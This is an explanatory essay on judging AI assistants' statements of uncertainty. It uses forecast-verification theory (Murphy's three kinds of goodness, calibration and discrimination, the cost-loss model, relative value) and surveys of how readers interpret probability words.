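# Judging how AI systems communicate uncertainty: decision value against user preference

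## What makes a statement of uncertainty good

AI assistants often say how likely their answers are to be correct, either in words ("I'm fairly sure") or in numbers ("70%"). Such a statement is the assistant's stated confidence, and a phrase that lowers it, such as "I'm not sure, but", is a hedge. Developers and researchers can judge these statements by asking users which answer they prefer, or by checking whether people who read the answer make better decisions. Much of the theory behind the second approach comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists and economists have long tried to work out what a forecast is worth to the person who receives it.

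Suppose a shopper needs a new battery for a cordless vacuum cleaner, from a shop that doesn't accept battery returns, and asks two AI assistants whether a particular one will fit. The first replies, "Yes, this battery fits your model." The second says that it probably fits, with a chance of about 70%, but that the maker changed the connector partway through production, so the shopper should check the label on the old battery first. Assume that 70% is correct and that both assistants used the same product data. The shopper finds the first answer clearer, rates it higher and orders the battery, and learns whether it fits only when it arrives a few days later.

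In the shopping experiment in *RLHS* (2025), participants questioned an assistant, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated their satisfaction. They then learned how the purchase would have turned out and rated the assistant again. The two ratings measure different things, and describing what each leaves out requires some terminology.

### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Forecasters and the people who use forecasts have often disagreed about which forecasts are good. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) attributed much of this disagreement to confusion about what "good" means, and distinguished three meanings. Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happens. Value is the benefit decision-makers gain by using the forecasts.

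Consistency is the least familiar of these. A forecaster who thinks rain is 50% likely but announces 20%, perhaps to improve a verification score, is being inconsistent. Wilson and Ebert explain in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean* that Murphy called this "hedging", which invites confusion because a hedge is usually a softening phrase. In Murphy's sense, an unsure forecaster who gives a flat "yes" has hedged, since the forecast departs from what the forecaster believes. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, notes that forecasting "rain today" amounts to giving a probability of 1, and quotes Murphy as calling the neglect of uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency". Murphy thought that ignoring uncertainty also generally did the greatest possible damage to a forecast's quality and value.

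Outsiders can rarely check a human forecaster's consistency. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) examined 590 days of temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City. They could not assess consistency because they had no access to what the forecasters privately thought, and they could not measure value because they had not studied the people who used the forecasts. They therefore assessed only quality, which is what most verification work measures.

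Language models are easier to examine in this respect, because a researcher can ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers conflict. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses that count to measure the model's intrinsic confidence, the nearest thing it has to a forecaster's private judgement. The decisiveness of an answer is the probability a reader would give the claim based on the wording alone, though in practice a second language model usually stands in for the reader. The smaller the gap between confidence and decisiveness, the more faithful the answer. If 70% of repeated runs agree that the battery fits, a flat "yes" has a decisiveness near 1, a gap of 0.3 and a faithfulness score of 0.7. The answer "about 70% likely" scores 1.

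A model that is nearly always confident could do well on this measure by never hedging. Researchers therefore average the scores across levels of intrinsic confidence, with equal weight for each level. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on that average. These scores are unimpressive, because a model that stated everything flatly would get about 0.5, and one that called every answer a coin-flip would get about 0.75. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models scored around 0.5 or lower when they weren't instructed to express doubt. Many of them gave almost entirely decisive answers even when they were very uncertain. Prompts that asked for uncertainty raised the score by up to 0.2, though no single wording worked best for every model.

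Faithfulness does not depend on whether the answers are true. A model that gives the same wrong answer on every run, and states it without hedging, is perfectly faithful. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also separates faithfulness, which compares an answer's wording with the model's own confidence, from calibration in the traditional sense, which compares confidence with correctness. Someone has to check correctness from outside the model.

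### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are the two qualities that matter most in stated confidence, and an assistant can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the answers are correct. If an assistant attaches "70%" to 100 answers and 70 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

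Three hypothetical assistants answer the same 200 questions about whether a part fits a machine, and they differ only in the confidence they state. Each correctly answers 90 of the 100 questions about well-documented products and 50 of the 100 about obscure products.

| | Stated confidence, documented products (90 of 100 correct) | Stated confidence, obscure products (50 of 100 correct) | Calibrated | Discriminates |
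|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 70% | 70% | Yes | No |
| Assistant B | 90% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant C | 99% | 80% | No | Yes |

Assistant A attached "70%" to 200 answers and got 140 of them right, so its calibration is perfect. But its confidence doesn't much help a shopper decide which parts to double-check, because the number never changes. Assistant B's confidence averages 76% on its correct answers and 57% on its wrong ones, so the shopper can double-check only the answers marked 50%. Assistant C sorts the questions exactly as B does, so a user who had kept records could correct its numbers. But a user who takes C's "80%" at face value will order parts that fit only half the time.

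Real forecasts show the same mixture. Brown reports on two experienced forecasters who gave probabilities of aircraft icing near several large American cities. In their short-term forecasts, the average probability was 0.66 when icing occurred and 0.37 when it did not. Their longer-range outlooks separated the cases less well, at 0.59 and 0.45. But the short-term forecasts were too high overall: they averaged 0.46, while icing occurred only 35% of the time. The outlooks averaged 0.52, and icing occurred 52% of the time. Matching on average is a weaker property than calibration, which requires a match at each stated probability. The short-term forecasts had better discrimination but more bias, so which set was better depends on which property matters more. Proper scoring rules combine these aspects into a single number, but that number alone doesn't show which one went wrong.

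Calibration also shows why more hedging is not always better. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models choose verbal descriptions of likelihood to match probabilistic information. (In the title, "consistent" means using the same words on repeated runs, which differs from Murphy's use of the term.) The models tended to use hesitant words where the information supported a clearer statement. Some of this hesitancy may be sensible, since the study's calibration score penalised models that avoided the extreme descriptions. Even so, the finding contrasts with *MetaFaith*, where models usually expressed too little doubt. The tasks differ, and a model could plausibly show both faults, sounding too certain on factual questions when nobody asks about uncertainty and too hesitant when asked to put a probability into words.

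### Value comes through decisions

"Forecasts possess no intrinsic value", Murphy wrote, in a line that Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote at the head of *Decisions, decisions…!*. Forecasts acquire value by influencing what their users decide. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, forecasts have economic value only if, for at least some possible forecasts, the best action differs from what the user would have done anyway. Value is therefore relative to a baseline, the information the person already had, and it differs between people who receive the same words. The hedged answer about the battery helps the shopper who would otherwise have ordered at once. A shopper who always checks the label gains nothing from it, and one whose shop gives free refunds gains very little.

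A high-quality forecast can therefore have little value, and the reverse is also possible. *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain online, gives an example of each. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is of high quality but almost no use, since everyone there expects clear skies. A computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots does badly on most standard measures, yet it may still be very valuable to a forecaster writing a public warning. Similarly, an AI assistant's well-calibrated certainty is of almost no use on questions where the user had no doubt.

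Better quality usually increases value, but Murphy reported that the relationship is nonlinear, and that value can even fall as quality rises if quality means just one of its aspects. Brown gives the same warning about single measures. An assistant that moved from B's pattern of confidence to A's would stay perfectly calibrated, but its users would lose the signal they had used to decide what to check. More recent work still distinguishes quality from value. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) describes a mismatch between how meteorologists verify forecasts and what decision-makers care about, and argues for assessing calibration at the level of decisions. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026), a control engineering paper, credits Murphy with the three-way division.

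*Forecast verification* allows deliberate over-forecasting where missing an event would have serious consequences. At an airport, for example, over-forecasting fog may be worth the many false alarms. But a built-in bias suits only users who face those consequences. Wilks argues that probabilities avoid this problem, because the forecaster reports how likely the event is and each user decides how much risk to accept. The cost-loss model reduces that decision to comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents. Wilks's position seems stronger for a general-purpose assistant, which rarely knows how much a mistake would harm the person asking. A blanket "consult a professional" is the same kind of over-forecasting, given without knowing whether the consequences justify it.

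The form of a statement can matter as much as the knowledge behind it. In *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, a RAND Corporation study, the economists Nelson and Winter (1960) developed methods for putting a dollar value on weather information, from climatological averages to a perfect forecast, and applied them to typical business decisions. Their results suggested that forecasters could make forecasts more valuable without improving their forecasting skill, by finding a better form in which to communicate their inferences. Nelson and Winter analysed decisions on paper, so their results show a possible gain but do not measure how real users respond. Form also made the difference in the two answers about the battery, where both assistants had the same product data but only one gave the shopper anything to act on.

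### What a preference rating records

A preference rating is a user's or annotator's judgement of which answer is better, or how helpful an answer was, made without testing the decision that followed. Companies may let chat users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. They can also pay annotators to choose between two replies to the same question, or to grade a single reply for helpfulness on a numbered scale.

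Developers also use ratings to train AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use many of people's choices between pairs of answers to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), these methods still learn mostly from coarse signals about whole replies, such as thumbs up or down and comparisons.

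The shopper's rating of the two battery answers records a question, two replies and a choice between them. It can't measure consistency, because the rater saw only one reply from each assistant and couldn't tell how often either would change its answer on another run. It partly reflects quality, since a careful annotator may check whether the battery fits and mark down a wrong answer. No single judgement can capture calibration, because "70% likely" is neither right nor wrong on one occasion and can only be tested over a long run of such statements. The rating also can't measure value, because the shopper gave it before the parcel came and nobody recorded what the shopper would have bought without advice.

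The mark also covers the whole reply, so developers cannot tell from it whether the shopper disliked the hedge or just the length. *Feedback by Design* proposes an interface in which users highlight and comment on particular passages. Developers would then know more precisely what people like, which matters because people may not read an answer they find tiresome, but they still would not know whether the advice led to a good outcome.

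Ratings collected after users learn how their choices turned out come closer to measuring decision value. In the *RLHS* experiment, participants became less satisfied with the assistant trained on immediate ratings once they learned the consequences of their choices. But even a rating made in hindsight reflects luck as well as the quality of the advice. If ten shoppers order the battery because of a flat "yes", about seven will find that it fits and will have good reason to be pleased with the assistant, even though checking the old label would have saved the other three their money.

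## Defining the user's decision and what mistakes cost

How useful a stated 70% confidence is depends on what the reader can do about the 30% chance of error, and on what that would cost. An evaluator therefore has to define a decision before measuring decision value. Meteorologists usually do this with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century and has only two actions and two outcomes. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes it for someone who faces a particular kind of bad weather, such as ice on a road. They can pay a cost C to grit the road, which prevents all the damage. If they do nothing and ice forms, they lose L.

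| | Ice forms | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Grit the road | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

### When to take the precaution

Suppose the probability of ice is q. Gritting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L if ice forms and nothing if it doesn't, so its average cost over many such nights is q × L. Gritting is cheaper when C is less than q × L, which is when q is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. If gritting costs a tenth of what an icy road would, the person should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%, even though most of the gritting will turn out to be unnecessary.

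For an AI assistant, the bad event is a wrong answer and the precaution is checking it. If the assistant's stated confidence is calibrated, the chance that an answer is wrong is 1 minus that confidence, so the user should check when stated confidence is below 1 − C/L. If checking costs 2 and relying on a wrong answer costs 20, the cost-loss ratio is 0.1 and the user should check anything below 90%. At 70%, relying on the answer would cost 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average, compared with 2 for a check. At 95%, it would cost 1 on average, so checking isn't worth it. The shopper who hears that a battery is 70% likely to fit should look at the old label, unless looking would cost more than 30% of what they would lose on a useless battery.

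Some people already reason roughly like this. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. One said that stated confidence could help determine "how much research I should put in myself". In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering the consequences of an error, while 11% said they did not verify at all. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would have a greater impact and when the answer seemed less logical, which correspond informally to L and q. These are self-reports, so they don't show how accurately people weigh the two.

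### Relative value

To judge an assistant over many decisions, an evaluator can compare the user's average expense with two benchmarks. One is the expense of a user who knows only the base rate, meaning how often the bad event happens overall. This user has no way to tell one case from another, so they either always take the precaution, at a cost of C, or never take it, at an average cost of the base rate times L, whichever is cheaper. The other benchmark is the expense with a perfect forecast, when the user pays C only on the occasions that need it. Relative value, V, is the share of the possible saving that the real forecast delivers:

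V = (expense with base rate only − expense with forecast) / (expense with base rate only − expense with perfect forecast)

A perfect forecast has a V of 1, and a forecast that is no better than the base rate has a V of 0. If V is negative, the user would have done better to ignore the forecast.

The three hypothetical assistants each answered 200 questions about machine parts and got 60 wrong, a base rate of 30%. Assistant A always stated 70% confidence. B stated 90% for well-documented products and 50% for obscure ones, which matched how often it was right. C stated 99% for well-documented products and 80% for obscure ones. The table gives V for four users who each lose 20 from a wrong answer but lose different amounts by checking.

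| Cost of a check | User checks below | V of Assistant A | V of Assistant B | V of Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 85% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 75% | 0 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| 8 | 60% | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

The user whose checks cost 5 would check everything if they knew only the base rate, because checking nothing would cost 6 on average. With a perfect forecast, they would check only the wrong answers, at an average cost of 1.5. With Assistant B, they check the answers about obscure products at 5 each and accept the rest, where errors cost an average of 2 per answer. The overall average is 3.5, so V is (5 − 3.5) / (5 − 1.5), or 0.43. With Assistant C, they accept everything, because even its lower figure of 80% is above their threshold, and their average cost rises to 6.

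Assistant A is perfectly calibrated but useless to all of these users. Miscalibration harms a user only when it moves an answer across their own threshold. Assistant C's overconfidence therefore doesn't harm the user who checks answers below 85%, because its two figures still fall on the correct sides of that threshold.

Richardson calculated V for forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), made five days ahead, of whether more than 1 millimetre of precipitation would fall in 24 hours. They covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Each forecast was a yes or no from a single run of the centre's computer model. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 could get up to about 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those with a ratio above 0.6 or below 0.2 got no benefit.

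A value curve plots V against the cost-loss ratio. For a yes/no forecast, the curve typically has a single hump, which peaks where the ratio equals the base rate. A user at that point has the most to gain from information, because always taking the precaution costs the same as never taking it. The height of the peak is the hit rate (the share of wet days on which the forecast predicted rain) minus the false alarm rate (the share of dry days on which it predicted rain).

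### Why one yes or no suits only some users

The threshold rule also explains where the curve reaches zero. A "no" is useful only to people for whom the remaining risk is low enough to accept, and a "yes" only to people for whom the risk is high enough to act on. The limits of 0.2 and 0.6 imply that it rained after roughly 20% of the "no" forecasts and 60% of the "yes" forecasts. Someone with a ratio of 0.1 should take the precaution after either forecast, and someone with a ratio of 0.7 after neither. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) derives the same two conditions for medical prediction models. A model improves on treating nobody if the rate of the condition among the patients it flags is above the treatment threshold, and on treating everybody if the rate among the patients it doesn't flag is below it.

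Any yes/no answer thus has a threshold built in. If an assistant replies "Yes, it fits" whenever the chance of a fit is above 60%, that threshold is right for a shopper with a cost-loss ratio of 0.4. But a shopper with a ratio of 0.1 needs to know whether the chance is 65% or 98%, and can't tell from the answer.

ECMWF also runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs in this ensemble that produce rain gives a probability. When Richardson converted the probabilities back into yes/no forecasts at thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, each version helped some users but not others. When each user instead acted at the threshold that suited them, everyone gained more than from the single run, and the forecasts helped a much wider range of people. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*,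 found that the value of river flow forecasts in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin also depended on matching the threshold to the user. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.8 got a relative value of about 0.6 by acting only on probabilities above 90%, but did worse than they would have by relying on the base rate if they acted on anything above 10%. For a user with a ratio of 0.1, the 10% threshold worked better.

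AI weather models show a similar gain. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) adapted Aardvark Weather, which issues single forecasts, to produce an ensemble. For unusually high or low temperatures, winds and pressures one day ahead, the single forecast had value at cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.89. The extra training also made the average forecast more accurate, so the switch to probabilities may explain only part of the difference.

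These advantages depend on calibration. Murphy (1977) showed that fully reliable probabilities are never worth less than yes/no forecasts or the base rate, whatever the user's cost-loss ratio. Unreliable probabilities can be worth less to some users, as Assistant C's are, though in Murphy's examples moderate unreliability rarely reversed the ranking. Published value curves can also overstate the value of probability forecasts because, as Laugesen and colleagues point out, many assume that each user has picked the best possible threshold, which nobody can know in advance. In their own river forecasts, which were well calibrated, users who set the threshold equal to their cost-loss ratio got close to the value they would have had with the best threshold.

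### Choosing the users, the actions and the payoffs

An evaluator who applies the model to an AI assistant has to decide whose decisions to count. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from the few studies that had estimated them: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. For checking answers, these ratios would mean thresholds between 87.5% and 99%. Users with such high thresholds need an assistant that can reliably tell 90% from 99%, and have little use for one that is accurate only in the middle of the scale. Casual users may have much lower thresholds, since looking up a film's release year can be more trouble than getting it wrong.

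Which system is better can depend on which users the evaluation considers. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* simulated farmers who protect crops from frost using forecasts 15 days ahead. Choosing an AI model over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble cut costs by up to 15% for hardy crops but raised them by up to 11% for sensitive ones, although standard measures rated the two about equally. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* found that in some southern European cities, the better model depended on how expensive protection was relative to the loss it would prevent. ECMWF's physics-based model caught more of the dangerous events and was better for users with cheap protection, while ECMWF's AI model gave fewer false alarms and was better for users with expensive protection.

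The evaluator also has to list the user's possible actions. A user can trust an answer, check it, ask an expert or drop the matter, and the method extends to all four by comparing their average costs. Suppose again that a wrong answer costs 20 and a check costs 2, but the check catches only three-quarters of errors. An expert costs 5 and catches them all. If the chance of error is q, trusting the answer costs 20q on average, checking costs 2 + 5q, and asking the expert costs 5. The user should trust answers with more than about an 87% chance of being right, check those between 40% and 87%, and ask the expert about the rest. If there is no expert, and dropping the matter means giving up something worth 4, the user should drop it when that chance is below 60%.

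The first threshold fell from 90% to 87% because the check was imperfect. Richardson's general version of the rule accounts for this by dividing the cost of the precaution by the part of the loss it can prevent, which gives 2/15 here. The evaluator has to find out how much of the loss checking prevents, and can't assume that users with a search box will correct every wrong answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI answers to difficult medical questions, along with links and a web search for verifying them. Some participants also saw how uncertain the AI was, and one type of display made them check less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, possibly because the questions were so hard.

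The number of options a user has can also change whether a forecast is worth using. Laugesen and colleagues found that users with cost-loss ratios above 0.6 should ignore river forecasts for the second week ahead when making a yes/no decision. Those users did benefit from the forecasts when they could match their spending to five levels of flow.

Users of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, must also choose when to check the agent's work. Confirming every step is slow, but an error found only at the end can mean starting again. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time. In a trial with 48 participants, its schedule cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. The model counts only time, so it would need to include other losses for steps that users can't undo, such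 as sending a payment.

Someone then has to set the payoffs. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of an error as the amount a user would pay to avoid it, but their "user" is the organisation that deploys the model. For medical diagnosis, they multiply a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, roughly 1 in 1,500, to get $333. (They also give the estimate as about $1,000.) This calculation counts the hospital's possible legal costs but not the harm to the patient. If a second opinion cost $50, a hospital using the $333 figure would want one whenever confidence fell below 85%, while a patient who put the harm at $50,000 would want one below 99.9%. For an assistant that advises the public, the people who bear the loss should probably set the payoffs.

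Since such figures are rough, it makes sense to repeat the calculation over a range of them. Zellinger and Thomson did this when they compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with faster models on difficult mathematics questions. If waiting cost nothing, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. If waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. A company with that waiting cost only needs to know whether a mistake costs it more or less than $10.

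Other results depend more on their assumptions. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) estimated how much power companies could afford to pay to have repair crews in place before a storm. The break-even cost was $1,546 per county per day under its central assumptions, and ten times that under higher estimates of the value of lost electricity and of how much faster the crews restore it. A company can use the value curve without estimating the value of lost electricity, because it can find its place on the curve from the ratio of its own costs.

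Medical researchers use a decision curve to show how a model's net benefit changes with the decision threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains the threshold, t, as the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good. For AI answers, t is the cost-loss ratio. Net benefit is the share of all answers that are wrong and checked, minus t/(1 − t) times the share that are right and checked. For the user whose checks cost 5, t is 0.25, and Assistant B has a net benefit of 0.17, compared with 0.07 for checking everything and 0 for checking nothing. If the curves of two assistants cross within the plausible range of t, the evaluator should report both results without declaring a winner.

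### Objections to the model

The threshold rule minimises average cost, which suits someone who makes many small decisions and can absorb a bad result. Someone who faces a single ruinous loss may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. Richardson therefore replaces money with utility, a number for how good an outcome is to the person concerned. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. To find the utility of paying for a check, the evaluator offers the person a hypothetical choice between paying for it and taking a gamble that gives the worst outcome with some probability and the best otherwise. The person's threshold is the probability of the worst outcome at which they find the two options equally good. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, someone indifferent to risk would say 10%. If a more cautious person says 4%, they should check every answer that has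 less than a 96% chance of being correct.

The effect of risk aversion depends on the stakes. Laugesen and colleagues compared four levels of risk aversion and found that the level barely changed the value of forecasts for yes/no decisions about moderately high river flows, but mattered more as the potential damage grew. *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio* (Matte and colleagues, 2017) applied a utility function to flood warnings on a river in Quebec. For a cautious decision-maker, the value of the warnings depended closely on how reliable they were about the highest flows. The plain cost–loss ratio is probably good enough for everyday questions to an assistant, while a utility function is safer for medical or legal ones.

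Utility also helps with harms that have no price, because the person only has to say which outcomes they prefer. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering among the losses, though they accept that the model needs a number for it. When people refuse to make such comparisons, or the harm falls on someone who wasn't consulted, an organisation can set a limit on uncorrected errors and measure how much checking it takes to stay within it. Ahuja (2026) did this in *The Checking Problem* for the kind of document work financial firms do, with a limit of 1%. A reviewer had to check all the output of AI tools that stated no confidence, but only 49% when the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence. With those requirements, errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. This was a small study by one researcher, and when the tools summarised real fund documents, their stated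 confidence barely helped to identify which claims were correct.

Many questions have no obvious decision attached. Someone who asks why Saturn has rings may do nothing with the answer, and relative value is undefined without an action. One reply is that even a curious reader decides whether to look further or repeat the claim to others, although the consequences are small. Another is that an evaluator can average over many possible cost-loss ratios, as the Brier score does if the ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Neither reply helps much with answers that people read for enjoyment or company, where a preference rating seems more sensible.

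A harder problem is that V assumes users apply the rule. Laugesen and colleagues knew of no published study of real decisions in which people set their threshold equal to their cost-loss ratio. Users may not even read a percentage as the chance that the answer is correct. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed did, but others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The threshold rule doesn't help someone who reads "85%" as "most of this is right", because the rule requires the chance that the particular claim they are relying on is wrong.

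## Turning confidence expressions into probabilities

The threshold rule requires a probability, but AI assistants mostly answer in words, and many answers give no sign of doubt. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, reports that ChatGPT got 67% of them wrong but hedged only 7.5% of its answers. To work out how much such answers harm their readers, an evaluator has to assign each one a probability. They can ask the model for it, look up the model's wording in a table based on surveys, or ask readers how likely they think the answer is to be correct. These methods often give different results.

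### Asking the model for a number

A percentage needs no conversion, and an evaluator can easily collect thousands of them. Ulmer and colleagues also report that people tend to prefer numbers when they receive advice, even though they prefer words when they give it.

However, the confidence a model reports depends on how the evaluator asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models a question with a possible answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. On average, the models' confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer was labelled as their own. When the models chose from seven labels between "very low" and "very high", the gap was 27 points, although that figure assumes the labels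 are equally spaced from 0 to 100%.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several ways of measuring confidence in 23 fairly small models. The models' stated percentages were less well calibrated than their verbal hedges or any other measure, and tended to be multiples of five. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, found that the percentages stated by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched its actual accuracy less closely than its ordinary wording did on two of three sets of factual questions. But the percentages separated correct answers from incorrect ones better on all three.

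### Looking phrases up in a table

Psychologists have surveyed people about what probability words mean since at least the 1960s, and evaluators can use the results to score the words that users read. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several surveys into a table of 115 phrases, with "impossible" at 0%, "toss-up" at 50% and "definite" at 99%. Each value is based on 336 ratings on average. No table can cover every wording, so Tao and colleagues trained a small model on human ratings to assign a number to a whole sentence. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with nearly 14 for GPT-5 on the same task.

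The average reading of a phrase can hide a lot of disagreement. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) report in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that readings of the word cluster near zero and near 50%, so the average of about 37% probably matches few readers. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are serious. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues describe, "possible" suggested a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, even though the two were equally common.

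Official scales haven't settled what probability a word like "likely" conveys. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% to NATO. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that people's readings of the IPCC's terms often didn't match the IPCC's table, and that showing them the table helped only slightly.

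Models may also use the phrases differently from people. When Duan and colleagues applied their table to GPT-4o's answers to a set of school maths problems, it separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance. They therefore fitted a new number to each phrase, based on how often a given model was right when it used that phrase. A company could use the fitted numbers to turn its model's words into more accurate percentages before showing them to users. But the fitted numbers are unsuitable for judging the words themselves. If a model's "very likely" answers were right only 55% of the time, a fitted table would set "very likely" to about 55%, and the model would look calibrated. Yet *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "very likely" to mean 84% on average, so the model would mislead most of its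 readers.

### The reader function

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a reader function, which takes a question and a text and returns the probability that a reader gives to each possible answer. A text is calibrated for a reader if that reader's probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so the same text can be calibrated for one audience but not another.

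Suppose an assistant describes 100 answers as "likely" to be correct, and 75 of them are. An intelligence analyst who uses NATO's scale might read "likely" as 75%, the middle of its range, and would find the assistant calibrated. Another reader, who takes "likely" to mean 50%, would find it underconfident. If a wrong answer costs each of them $20 and a check costs $8, both should rely on any answer with more than a 60% chance of being correct. The analyst therefore relies on all 100, at an average cost of $5 per answer, while the other reader checks them all at $8 each.

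The second reader is less unusual than they may seem. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland interpreted "likely" as 50% or less. This may be because some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche to be high.

European regulators define ranges for words such as "common" and "rare" in medicine leaflets, which pharmacists can learn but patients seldom know. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, whose estimates averaged 34% for the word "common" and 8% for the equivalent number. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis, found that verbal descriptions of side effects influenced people's hypothetical decisions about taking a drug more than numbers did.

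Developers can't simply invert a reader function to choose the right word for a number. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 45% of participants chose "common" to describe a frequency of 1 in 200, which the European guideline calls "uncommon". The statin patients, who were given the word, took it to mean a far higher frequency. The two groups did different tasks, but the contrast suggests that developers should be careful when using surveys to pick hedges. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for example, matches levels of model confidence to hedges using a meta-analysis of 35 expressions. Readers' interpretations of the resulting hedges still need to be tested.

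### What people infer from AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured what people infer from the answers of three older models: GPT-3.5 (2022), Google's PaLM 2 (2023) and the small version of GPT-4o (2024). Each of 301 participants saw 40 answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw those probabilities.

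In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. People's estimates were much worse calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people trusted the answers too much. The size of that gap may be specific to the experiment, because the researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence. The models got only 50–63% of them right, so anyone who expected their usual accuracy would have overestimated them.

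People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75–78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the correct one only 59–60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Excessive trust can't explain this gap, because adding ten points to every estimate wouldn't change their order. The models' internal probabilities contained information that was missing from their explanations.

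In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' estimates rose with each step. Their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation. The shortest explanations had a median of 9 words and gave no reasoning, while the long ones had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. A phrase table would not capture this effect, because it gives "I am somewhat sure" the same number in an explanation of any length.

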